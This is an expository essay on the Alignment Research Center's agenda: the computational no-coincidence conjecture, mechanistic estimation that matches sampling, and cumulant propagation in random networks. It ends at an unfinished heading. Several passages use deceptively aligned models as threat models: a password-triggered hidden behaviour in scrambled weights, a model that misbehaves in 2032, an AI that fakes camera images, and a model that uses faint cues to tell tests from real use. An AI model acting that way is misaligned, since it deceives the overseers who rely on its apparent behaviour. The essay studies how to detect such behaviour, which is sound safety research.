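Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. In 2023, ARC formulated a precise version for a restricted class of computations called reversible circuits, and Neyman published it in 2025. A reversible circuit operates on bits through small gates, each of which gives different outputs for different inputs, so one can always work out the circuit's input from its output. Neyman considers reversible circuits C that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros.

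The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has the property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" here means that the advice's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, so the advice may be longer than the circuit but not exponentially longer. Neyman believes advice of nearly the same length as the circuit would probably be enough.

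The property has to be too rare to occur by chance. Suppose a random reversible circuit shuffles the 3n-bit strings at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none do is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, or roughly e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 20, we would expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman's recipe for random circuits allows at most about 10^70,000 different circuits of that size, so we should not expect even one of them to have the property by chance.

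Such circuits do exist, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the final zeros into ones. The calculation doesn't apply to this circuit because its structure is very simple. The conjecture is in effect that every circuit with the property has some structure that short advice can identify.

The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker than a demand for proofs. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a search through exponentially many candidates would find nothing, there is a short proof that it would find nothing. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP = coNP is false. Hilton explains in a comment on the post that the 99% verifier only has to detect structure that makes a circuit non-random in a way that could give it the property.

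Neyman describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different strings matter for that circuit. On average, one of them should produce an output ending in n zeros, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. When none does, there is no further reason for it. V must therefore accept any circuit of this type, although most of them lack the property. An explanation in this sense may show only that a behaviour that seemed extremely unlikely had about a one-in-three chance of occurring.

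There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. In the discussion under *A computational no coincidence principle*, Neyman reports that when ARC generated small random circuits and kept those with the property, it was obvious from looking at them why they had it. Large circuits might be different. Hilton adds that ARC proved a similar principle for graphs with far too many triangles, but for a relatively uninteresting reason. Two other researchers extended the result to polygons. ARC moved on to circuits because these settings were too simple. Neyman acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

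### What random networks do by default

Reversible circuits are very different from language models. To apply the principle to neural networks, we first need to know how a network without learned structure behaves, because only a departure from that behaviour counts as a coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out this baseline for very wide networks with random weights.

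Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, under standard approximations for wide networks, a network gives nearly independent outputs for unrelated inputs exactly when the nonlinear function its neurons apply has an average of zero. In a wide ReLU network, their formula gives two unrelated inputs a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. The correlation grows because a ReLU's average output is positive, about 0.4 for a standard normal input, and every input shares that positive part. If each neuron subtracts the average, the correlations shrink towards zero. They also shrink with tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric about zero.

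A deep random ReLU network can be expected to produce almost the same output for every input, so this behaviour needs no special explanation. It would be very surprising in a random tanh network.

Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property meant to be rare is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every position. As stated, it is not rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and if the outputs are nearly independent, the chance of none is again about 37%. No verifier could accept all of those networks and still reject 99% of random ones. Changing the condition so that only half of the positions must be negative would make the property extremely rare again.

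A harder problem is that Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially as networks get wider, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. The conjecture requires a probability so tiny that even a little remaining dependence could make an estimate of it badly wrong. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true, and their theorem about correlations does not depend on it.

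### How much the mathematical record supports

The main reason to believe the principle is that mathematics contains many surprising facts that people later explained. But this sample is biased, because mathematicians choose questions where they suspect a pattern and remember the ones that proved fruitful. One reader of Neyman's post argued that most true statements are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than a direct check. The reader's example was an arbitrarily chosen simple program that runs for thousands of steps without stopping.

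Hilton replied that such facts are not coincidences in ARC's sense. If it takes 10 bits to pick out one case, there are about 1,000 cases, and something with a 1% probability should happen in about 10 of them by chance. The principle applies only when a fact is so unlikely that chance should not produce it in any of the available cases. ARC therefore chose a property that no circuit should have by chance.

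The same reader pointed out that some patterns hold for a very long time before they break. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, however far one counts, numbers with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Apart from trivial cases at the start, this holds until 906,150,257. Number theory explains both the pattern and its failure. The Liouville function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for those with an odd number. Its running total tends to be negative, but it fluctuates enough to become positive occasionally. This case therefore supports ARC's position, and it also shows that checking many examples is a poor substitute for knowing why a pattern holds.

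Hilton's rule is less reassuring for trained networks. Training chooses among an enormous number of possible settings of a network's weights, and a network with a trillion weights has room to memorise billions of unconnected facts. Its low loss might then have no explanation much shorter than a list of those facts. Another reader asked whether a compressed table of the training data would count as an explanation. Neyman answered that ARC's explanations would contain regularities the network had learned from its data. The reader doubted that this would help with safety, because the table's entries could still interact in harmful ways.

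ARC would accept an explanation as large as the network itself, which makes it much easier to believe that one exists. But meeting that size limit means little, because the weights also meet it and already determine everything the network does. The explanation has to be in a form that lets an estimator match sampling.

Matolcsi doubts that such a form exists even for mathematics. People have used heuristic arguments for centuries, but no one has created a formal language for them as logicians did for proofs. He thinks creating one would be revolutionary, and that ARC's attempts had made little progress by the time he left.

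He also names a possible counterexample. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size divisible by 4, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for this. The obvious heuristic treats each pair of rows as independent, which gives an expected number of about 10⁻²³ grids of size 20. Yet grids of that size do exist, and one can be built using arithmetic modulo 19. Constructions like this explain particular sizes, but no known reason covers every multiple of 4.

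Matolcsi concludes that ARC is more or less committed to believing that the Hadamard conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. It could be false. In 2026 Alpöge disproved another well-known conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, with a counterexample short enough to fit in a social media post, as Monash Lens describes in *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*.

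When a heuristic fails, ARC generally answers that a more sophisticated argument would account for the failure. The corrections to the twin prime estimate and the construction for size 20 are good examples. But this is too easy a defence of the principle, because ARC could say the same about any unexplained fact, however long the search had gone on. Winer does accept a practical test. He writes that good examples of identified structure in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

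### What a counterexample would look like

No single circuit could refute the computational conjecture, because a verifier could have that circuit on a list of exceptions. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits that have the property, with no polynomial-length advice that works for all of them. A reader pointed out that showing the family is a counterexample would require a proof that its members have the property, and that proof could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replied that a disproof could still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without giving an example.

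The conjecture may be just as hard to prove. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC might still find a verifier that seems to work. Researchers will therefore probably learn more from trying to explain particular networks than from a proof or disproof of the conjecture.

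Neyman writes that refuting the conjecture might cause ARC to lose faith that networks are explainable and move to a new research direction. He says the conjecture could be false because of a flaw in its wording, but thinks it is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason. ARC has said that its overall agenda depends at least partly on the conjecture, but it had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time when Neyman published it.

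Behaviours without explanations would most damage ARC's hope of a guarantee against hidden behaviour. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe on one input in a trillion, for no reason that any usable advice can express. An estimator that presumed independence could greatly underestimate the chance of catastrophe. Tests would not reveal the mistake, so developers who trusted the estimate would be less safe than if they had none.

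Mechanistic explanations could still have more modest uses if the conjecture is false. The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, including ones that no training process would produce, while ARC only has to explain networks trained by gradient descent. An estimator that missed some behaviours could still be more accurate than sampling on most quantities, and developers could compare the two on behaviours common enough to test. It would add to the evidence about a model's safety but could not guarantee that the model is safe.

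A proof of the conjecture would not be enough for ARC. One reader urged the group to show that the claim about circuits implies the result it wants, and sketched a version for transformers that predict text. Nobody has established that link. The conjecture also covers only whether the advice exists, not how much work it would take to find.

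## Can explanations be found cheaply enough?

An explanation is useful to a developer only if finding it is practical. ARC's second bet is that explaining what a network does will take little more compute than training it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls this much riskier than the bet that explanations exist and gives it a less than 50% chance of being right. He told a reader that ARC is prepared to give up on a method that does not scale as well as training.

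How fast the compute needed for explanations grows with training compute matters more than how much they need today. Suppose that when training takes C operations, explaining the result takes C^1.1. For a small network trained with 10⁹ operations, the explanation would take about 8 times as much compute as the training, which a research group could easily run. For a network trained with 10²⁶ operations, it would take about 400 times as much, which no company would run. Success on small networks is therefore weak evidence about large ones unless researchers also measure this growth.

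### The mathematical record

Christiano's optimism comes partly from the history of mathematics. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. He hopes gradient descent can do both for neural networks.

The historical record suggests that explaining a pattern is not hopelessly harder than finding it, because the same people managed both with the same tools. The record is much less informative about how much work an explanation takes. Chebyshev noticed the bias among primes in 1853, and Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak published their explanation of it in 1994. One could count all of the intervening 141 years of number theory as work on that explanation, or almost none of it, since the theory also explains a great deal else. Christiano describes his bet as a hypothesis about scaling laws, and we cannot get the exponent from the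 historical record.

Mathematicians also search differently from gradient descent. They usually use a partial theory to decide where to look, so they have often begun to explain a result before they discover it. Gradient descent follows the slope of a loss, and can reach a solution without producing anything like a reason along the way. To find explanations by gradient descent, ARC would need a measure of their quality that improves as gradually as a loss does.

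In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano gives an earlier and more mechanical argument. If an explanation needs no more parameters than the network, a random search that could find the network could find the explanation just as fast, because it would have no more combinations to try. The argument also works for a search that makes small random changes and keeps the improvements, as long as each improvement to the network requires an equal or smaller change to the explanation. Christiano thought the argument could probably be extended to gradient descent.

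But explanations can be larger than the thing they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, yet a correlation between cells might arise only because of one pattern of 250 cells. Christiano answered that such a pattern affects the statistics only if it turns up by chance often enough, so a search that uses as much computing as the simulation should find it too. He therefore conjectured that the computing needed to find an explanation is limited by the computing needed to find the network and run it. He had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

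He also argued that if this conjecture fails, other approaches may not work either. If no efficient method can distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that tamper with the cameras, developers could not train a detector for tampering even with perfectly labelled examples. He had no strong argument that efficient detection is always possible, and he expected that such an argument would also show that explanation is feasible.

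### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is a formal version of this hope. A network M_θ with weights θ receives a context c and a random input x. For example, in a program that plays out chess games, c could be a position and x the random choices made from there. An estimator G receives the weights, the advice π, the context and a tolerance ε, and must estimate the network's average output over x.

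The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every architecture has a mechanistic G, and every θ has some π not much longer than θ, such that two conditions hold for every ε. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

Here E_c is the average over random contexts, E_x is the average over random inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, G may use as much compute as 10,000 runs, and its average squared error must be at most 1/10,000 of the variance.

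Without the context c, π could just contain the answer. But c is random and π has to be ready before c is known, so π would need a table of answers for every possible context, and a context of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts because some context might encode an arbitrarily difficult program that π could not account for in advance.

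Neyman's example for ARC is a circuit with 100 input bits. A rough analysis estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap, while a mechanistic estimator has to find a reason for it. One possible reason is that the gates reuse inputs. For "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", treating the brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the correct probability is 1/8 because both brackets contain x₂. Advice to the estimator can include this overlap before anyone runs the circuit.

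Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to give a 1. The advice should then identify those bits and leave the estimator to check the settings. If the estimator could make only 512 checks, it would assume that half of the remaining settings give a 1, and its estimate would typically be off by about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for sampling. Because gains can be this modest, ARC promises only to match sampling in general.

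*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a note on ARC's research, divides the problem by where the weights come from. If the weights are random, the estimator needs no advice, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling for wide networks of this type. In the worst case, an adversary picks the weights and an all-knowing adviser picks the most helpful advice π. This case is mathematically clean, but it gives a developer no way to obtain the advice.

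ARC's "train and explain" version addresses this. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into advice, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices of training data, so the explaining algorithm can follow the whole training run. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts.

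Checking the explaining algorithm's advice afterwards may be impossible. If a training algorithm tried millions of random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average, the explaining algorithm could report this, but the finished weights would contain no short proof of it. ARC lets the estimator use the report without verifying it. Requiring verification would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the size of the network, which is a trillion for the largest models. Developers would have to rely on a theorem about average accuracy and could not confirm the advice for their particular model.

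Matching sampling would also be too weak a guarantee for catastrophes. If a failure has a tiny probability p, an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², and the principle allows a squared error of about ε²p. Answering zero therefore satisfies the principle until the budget reaches 1/p runs. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have so much structure it can exploit, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

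Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) describes ARC's first serious attempt to learn advice during training. The network had one very wide hidden layer, and gradient descent trained only the weights after it. The advice was a set of tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial in its inputs. When the hidden layer is wide enough, these tables take up no more room than the weights, and Neyman believed that ARC could build them alongside gradient descent. ARC had not solved the problem of using the tables. The estimator had to sum an infinite series built from them, and ARC could do this by brute force only when the hidden layer was extremely wide compared with the input.

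### One explanation for a whole network

In 2025 ARC imagined an estimator G(X|π) that uses an argument π to estimate a quantity X. Christiano now describes a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where m is the computing budget. If X is random, π can be empty and a larger m gives a better estimate. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π with roughly a trillion parameters that would let G_m answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need another n bits of advice.

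In the circuit with ten relevant bits, π would record which bits matter and G_m would check their settings. Christiano thinks a network's behaviour contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail like those settings. G_m would work through more of this detail as m grew, while π would contain only the structure that training had produced.

He set this out in comments under Matolcsi's post. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it constructively. As of 12 November 2026, the newest post on ARC's blog was still Winer's overview, so the revised plan has had much less public scrutiny than the one Matolcsi criticised.

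### Facts the weights cannot explain

In 2025, Matolcsi was most worried about empirical regularities, which are facts about the world or the training data that a model has learned and that cannot be explained further from its weights. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American history, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to take that fact as given. But if ARC could also take it as given that a model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, the explanation could miss deceptive alignment.

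Christiano replied that ARC had previously expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. This had worried him too, because one could then also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent, an estimator should be able to calculate that figure more accurately than one could by playing out games. ARC would accept facts without explanation only when they come from data whose source is unknown, such as human writing.

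Even there, Christiano wants the facts to be as simple as possible. A tiny set of parameters is enough to represent "Obama" following "Barack", but the statement that a model M always behaves nicely is about as complicated as M itself. So he would look for a large collection of simple facts about the data from which M's performance can be calculated. If M contained a branch that made it misbehave in 2032, the calculation would have to go through that branch.

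This is more convincing than a distinction chosen by hand, but it is easier to apply to data that is unrelated to the model. Christiano calls it absurdly complicated to suppose that the data source draws again whenever M misbehaves. Yet developers sometimes build training sets by discarding a model's bad answers, so later training data can depend on an earlier version of the model. An explaining algorithm could account for this filtering if it had a record of it, but if it received only the remaining examples, it might wrongly attribute the filter's effects to the world.

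Hilton initially hoped that ARC could postpone the problem of empirical regularities. He thought the best case for the agenda was a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks, since such a framework would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that the framework would still need to handle empirical regularities. After talking to others, Hilton conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid them, because any model capable of causing alignment problems will have learned from real data. The only exception he could think of was estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which he did not find compelling. He still expected empirical regularities to be no harder to handle than formal explanations, and easier to handle after them, but he agreed that ARC should do some work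 on both in parallel.

In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer proposes using samples to learn about the data, then calculating what the network does with that data. Suppose a network fails whenever its input exceeds 2, and its inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. If the mean is actually 0, the true failure rate is about 2.3%. Counting failures in 100 samples typically gives an error of about 1.5 percentage points. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, and calculating the failure rate from that estimate, cuts the error to about 0.5 points.

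The improvement depends on the inputs being normally distributed. If extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution, the calculation could be badly wrong. Winer accepts sampling for the data because, apart from possible data poisoning, nobody has optimised the data to fool the developers. That assumption is harder to defend when the data includes text written by other AI systems.

### Where to spend the effort

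ARC's 2025 plan gave the search for explanations a fixed share of the training compute and a loss meant to direct it towards what mattered. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a loss. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would normally count as better than one that treated them separately. A search rewarded for finding it might use up its compute reconstructing Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before it reached a plan to deceive. ARC considered starting from a catastrophe detector and tracing back to the relevant parts of the model, but had no method for the tracing.

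A defender of the plan argued that gradient descent already solves this problem. It can store "Obama follows Barack" as a separate fact and compress many facts about falling fruit into something more general, without anyone telling it which to do. An explanation learned in a similar way should take as given only what the model itself takes as given. A sceptic replied that gradient descent needs to capture only what lowers the loss, whereas ARC's search would have to capture scheming that doesn't affect performance without wasting effort on the countless other details that don't affect it either.

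In the 2026 version, Christiano thinks ARC no longer needs to choose which parts of a computation to explain. All the learned structure goes into π, and the estimator handles unstructured detail as its budget grows. That removes the dilemma about gravity, because apples and the Moon can remain separate facts about the data. It also means π has to capture everything the model learned, whereas under the old plan ARC could have explained only whatever might hide deception.

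Researchers must still choose which facts about the data to include, and Christiano wants roughly those the AI has learned. He reasons that because gradient descent trained the AI by lowering its loss, a description of the data good enough to predict the loss will include at least everything the AI could have learned. This argument seems weakest for facts that barely affect the loss. For example, a faint cue that separates tests from real use might improve a model's predictions very slightly. The model could learn this cue while a separately trained description of the data missed it, and a deceptively aligned model might depend on it.

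### Tools, people and other AI systems

An AI that solves problems with a Python interpreter succeeds partly because the interpreter works. If the AI searches the web or asks people for help, its success also depends on them. ARC answered in 2025 that the explanation should contain as much about these things as the model has learned. Matolcsi could not see how this was compatible with explaining why the AI actually succeeds. An explanation limited to the AI's beliefs might show only why the AI expected to succeed.

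Christiano says the aim is to explain the actual success rate. The explanation would include learned facts about the environment, for example that typing an expression into the calculator returns an accurate result. ARC would represent these facts as flexibly as ordinary machine learning does, and would train them to predict intermediate quantities in the calculation. This settles what ARC is trying to explain, but the facts still come from observation. If someone tampered with the calculator after training, the explanation would still rely on its results being accurate.

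Hilton acknowledged in his talk that a practical method would also have to follow a model through many steps, including calls to Python and their results, and that this sounds "scarily ambitious". The need for such breadth is one reason ARC studies problems from number theory and cryptography as well as neural networks.

Other agents raise a further difficulty. People usually explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. Matolcsi thinks there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents. But if an AI guards a diamond and has to keep it visible on camera, "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true whether it protects the diamond or fakes the picture. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI or hires people to do the work.

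The 2026 plan should rule out this shortcut for the model itself, because π has to describe the machinery that produces the behaviour. Christiano largely accepts Matolcsi's point about an AI that the model builds, however. Both the developers and the model that built the new system will be uncertain whether it is aligned. ARC would offer its methods to AI researchers as it does to human ones, with no guarantee that every later system would be aligned. An explanation of the original model alone would therefore give a developer much less protection if that model delegates most of its work.

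### What to explain during pretraining

Most of the computing used to train a language model has gone into pretraining, when the model learns to predict text rather than to do a particular task. Matolcsi asked what ARC would explain at that stage. ARC answered that it would explain why the model predicts text well, in enough detail to adapt the explanation later to any specific behaviour. Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in principle, since pretraining produces abilities that developers can later apply to many tasks, but he found it daunting to explain every ability before knowing which ones would matter.

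The revised plan includes this requirement. Because π is meant to explain the model itself, it can be found before anyone has a specific question about safety. But later training would change the weights, and updating the explanation to match would have to take a similar amount of compute. ARC has not yet demonstrated this on a language model.

Christiano thinks his answers make the agenda more ambitious but easier to test. He expects that if ARC is going to fail, it would probably also fail to explain networks in fully specified settings, such as a Python interpreter, so ARC could learn a good deal about its chances before it works with human data. Success there would still leave the problems about data and other agents unsolved.

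### Why ARC wants to watch training

Suppose one program always answers "safe" and another does the same unless it receives a secret 256-bit password. If someone scrambles both programs thoroughly enough, no feasible analysis can tell them apart, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Testing would fail too, because nobody would guess the password. A network with weights scrambled like this could not feasibly be analysed either, which is Winer's reason for monitoring training.

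Someone who watched the programmer write the password check before scrambling it would know about the danger. ARC hopes to be in the same position during gradient descent. Winer imagines a model that discovers chemicals that improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If the advice also contained that discovery, an estimate of the chance of catastrophe could reflect it even though no human knew the chemistry. Winer thinks it is probably possible to extract every such fact during training, though doing so from the finished model looks infeasible to him.

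There is no obvious reason to expect gradient descent to scramble a network as thoroughly as a cryptographer would, so analysing the weights after training may work well on many ordinary models. ARC wants a method that would also work on a model whose weights obscure its intentions.

Relying on access to training makes the method harder to apply to existing models. Matolcsi thought that if ARC completed its method while a company was still building on a base model it had trained in 2024, the plan could fail, or ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. A company that had kept the random seed, data and code could in principle repeat the run for the explaining algorithm, but it would pay for the training twice. Someone who had only downloaded the weights could not repeat the run.

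### Compressing the weights

ARC's best current guess is that the advice should be a compressed description of the network. Random weights have no description much shorter than themselves. If a network has structure that would mislead an estimator, someone who understood that structure should be able to describe the weights more briefly. Neyman suggests first building an estimator that works without advice on incompressible networks. For any other network, the advice would be a short program that quickly reconstructs its weights.

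The description must also be quick to use. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a dataset by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a short program can describe it completely. But running that program means repeating the training, which would take an estimator too long. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

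One-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, are a serious obstacle to finding such programs. Cryptographers use them to expand a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. If someone generated a network's weights this way, the weights would have a very short description, but nobody could find it from the weights.

For ordinary averages this might do little harm. If an estimator worked on truly random weights but failed on the imitation ones, sampling would reveal the failure and so provide an efficient test for telling the two apart, which is supposed to be impossible. The argument does not cover errors too rare for sampling to reveal, which matter most for catastrophes. It also does not help with a network that is clearly not random but whose useful description can be recovered only by inverting a one-way function.

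Watching the training would solve the problem if the short description appeared during the run, as the seed does in this example. But gradient descent might arrive at compressible weights without ever computing their short description. Neyman says he is unsure whether an explaining algorithm would have enough time to find that description while the network trains, though he thinks the idea is promising enough to explore.

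### The comparison with P = NP

This hope can seem to depend on P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. If ARC had to find short advice that made an estimator accurate for an arbitrary trained network, it might well need a general method for quickly finding solutions that are easy to check.

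Christiano's conjecture is narrower, because it limits the resources needed for an explanation by the resources needed to find and run the network. Someone who watches two 300-digit primes being multiplied learns the factors by watching, but no known method can recover them from the product alone in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The observer's success has no bearing on whether P equals NP. ARC's explaining algorithm is in the observer's position, and in the worst-case version of the principle an all-knowing adviser supplies π, so nobody has to search for it.

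The bet does not require P = NP, but it could still fail. A quick arithmetic test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors, and a training process could discover the fact this way. The explaining algorithm would then have to search for the factors if an adequate explanation had to name them, but not if the test result were explanation enough. Nobody knows how often gradient descent makes discoveries whose reasons take much more computation to find than the discoveries themselves.

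## Tests on networks with random weights

Networks with random weights are the easiest case for testing whether a mechanistic estimate can compete with sampling, because the estimator needs no advice for them. ARC has tested this with proofs, experiments and a public contest. Its main tool is cumulant propagation, which calculates means, variances, correlations and higher statistics layer by layer instead of running the network on inputs.

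### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a probability distribution. For a layer of neurons, the first-order cumulants are the neurons' average outputs. The second-order cumulants are the variances of those outputs and their covariances, which measure how strongly two neurons' outputs rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants involve up to three neurons and include the skewness, or lopsidedness, of each neuron's output. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above second order is zero, so the higher-order cumulants measure how far a layer's outputs are from normal.

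In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with inputs that are independent standard normal variables, so the averages are 0, the variances are 1, and all other cumulants are 0. The calculation then alternates between two steps until it reaches the output.

One step of the method calculates the effect of the weights. If a layer's outputs have averages μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the next layer has weight matrix W, the weighted sums have averages Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, and this step adds no error of its own.

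The other step, applying the ReLU, requires an approximation because even the averages after a ReLU depend on cumulants of every order. Wu and colleagues write the ReLU as a series of polynomials suited to normal variables and keep only the terms that matter up to a chosen order K. With K = 1, they track the averages and one number for the typical variance. K = 2 adds every covariance, and K = 3 adds every third-order cumulant. In a layer of 256 neurons, the covariance matrix has 65,536 entries and the third-order array has about 17 million.

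A small network shows why the covariances matter. It has one input x, drawn from the standard normal distribution, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The output is y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), and we want its average.

Each hidden neuron has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. If we assume the two neurons are independent, their difference has a mean of 0, a variance of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.826. If we also assume the difference is normally distributed, the mean output is 0.826 × 0.399, or about 0.329.

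But h₁ and h₂ are not independent, because one of them is always zero. Their product is therefore zero, and their covariance is 0 − 0.399², or −0.159. The variance of the difference becomes 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, and the estimate rises to 0.399. This is exact, because h₁ − h₂ equals x, which is normal. In most networks the difference would not be exactly normal, and correcting the remaining error would require third and higher orders.

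The K = 2 method in the paper uses a covariance formula that takes less compute because it keeps only the first term of the series. Here that gives a covariance of −0.25 instead of −0.159, and an estimate of about 0.434. The missing terms contain the square and higher powers of the correlation between the two sums entering the ReLUs, and they are large in this example because that correlation is −1. In the first layer of a random network of width 256, the correlation between two neurons is typically about 1/16, so the largest missing term is about 2% of the first term. The approximation therefore gets better as networks get wider.

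The quick formula doesn't work for a neuron's own variance, because a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at every width. The formula gives 0.25 for the variance of ReLU(x), but the true value is 0.341. Wu and colleagues calculate these terms separately, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method did worse than sampling.

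### The result for wide networks

The networks in the paper are multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. All layers have the same width n, and the weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/n. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate the average of each output over random inputs. It cannot just report the average over random networks, which is zero because positive and negative weights are equally likely, since each individual network has its own non-zero average.

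Sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of about ε², because it takes about 1/ε² runs of roughly n² operations each. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only about n/ε² operations, a reduction by a factor of n. Covariance propagation illustrates where the reduction comes from. It takes about as many operations as n runs of the network, but for wide networks its error shrinks like that of sampling with n² runs. For the third order and above, the reduction also depends on storing the cumulants as products of smaller arrays.

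The theorem requires the number of layers to stay fixed while the width grows, and the target error ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². For looser targets, it guarantees only that the method matches sampling. The theorem also omits constant factors that could be large, so it does not guarantee an advantage at any particular width. It covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, though the researchers expect to be able to extend the proof.

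Wu and colleagues therefore also tested their methods directly on ReLU networks, with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. They used five random networks for each shape and compared each estimate with the average of about 17 billion sampled runs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their methods were more accurate than sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases the methods reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage grew to a factor of around 1,000.

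The researchers also compared cumulant propagation with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did at these depths. Results for GELU and tanh, two other common activation functions, were similar to those for ReLU.

### Depth and running time

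The method gets less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their experimental results roughly follow that curve. With K = 4, doubling the depth would multiply the error by about 16. Sampling error does not grow with depth, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was already less accurate than sampling.

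By the same formula, making a network twice as wide would cancel the effect of making it twice as deep. Large language models are much wider than they are deep. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. So the shape of such models may not be the main obstacle, although they contain attention layers, which the theorem does not cover. In narrow networks, tracking higher orders can increase the error. The researchers also don't know how to match sampling when the width is fixed and the accuracy target gets stricter.

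The advantage is also only in the number of operations, and ARC acknowledges that its methods often take longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy. Both approaches consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which computers do very quickly, but cumulant propagation also needs other operations that make up a small share of the count but take most of the running time. ARC made no serious attempt to speed these up, and expects that more engineering would solve the problem. That seems plausible, but a developer would have to use the slower version until somebody does the work.

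### Rare events

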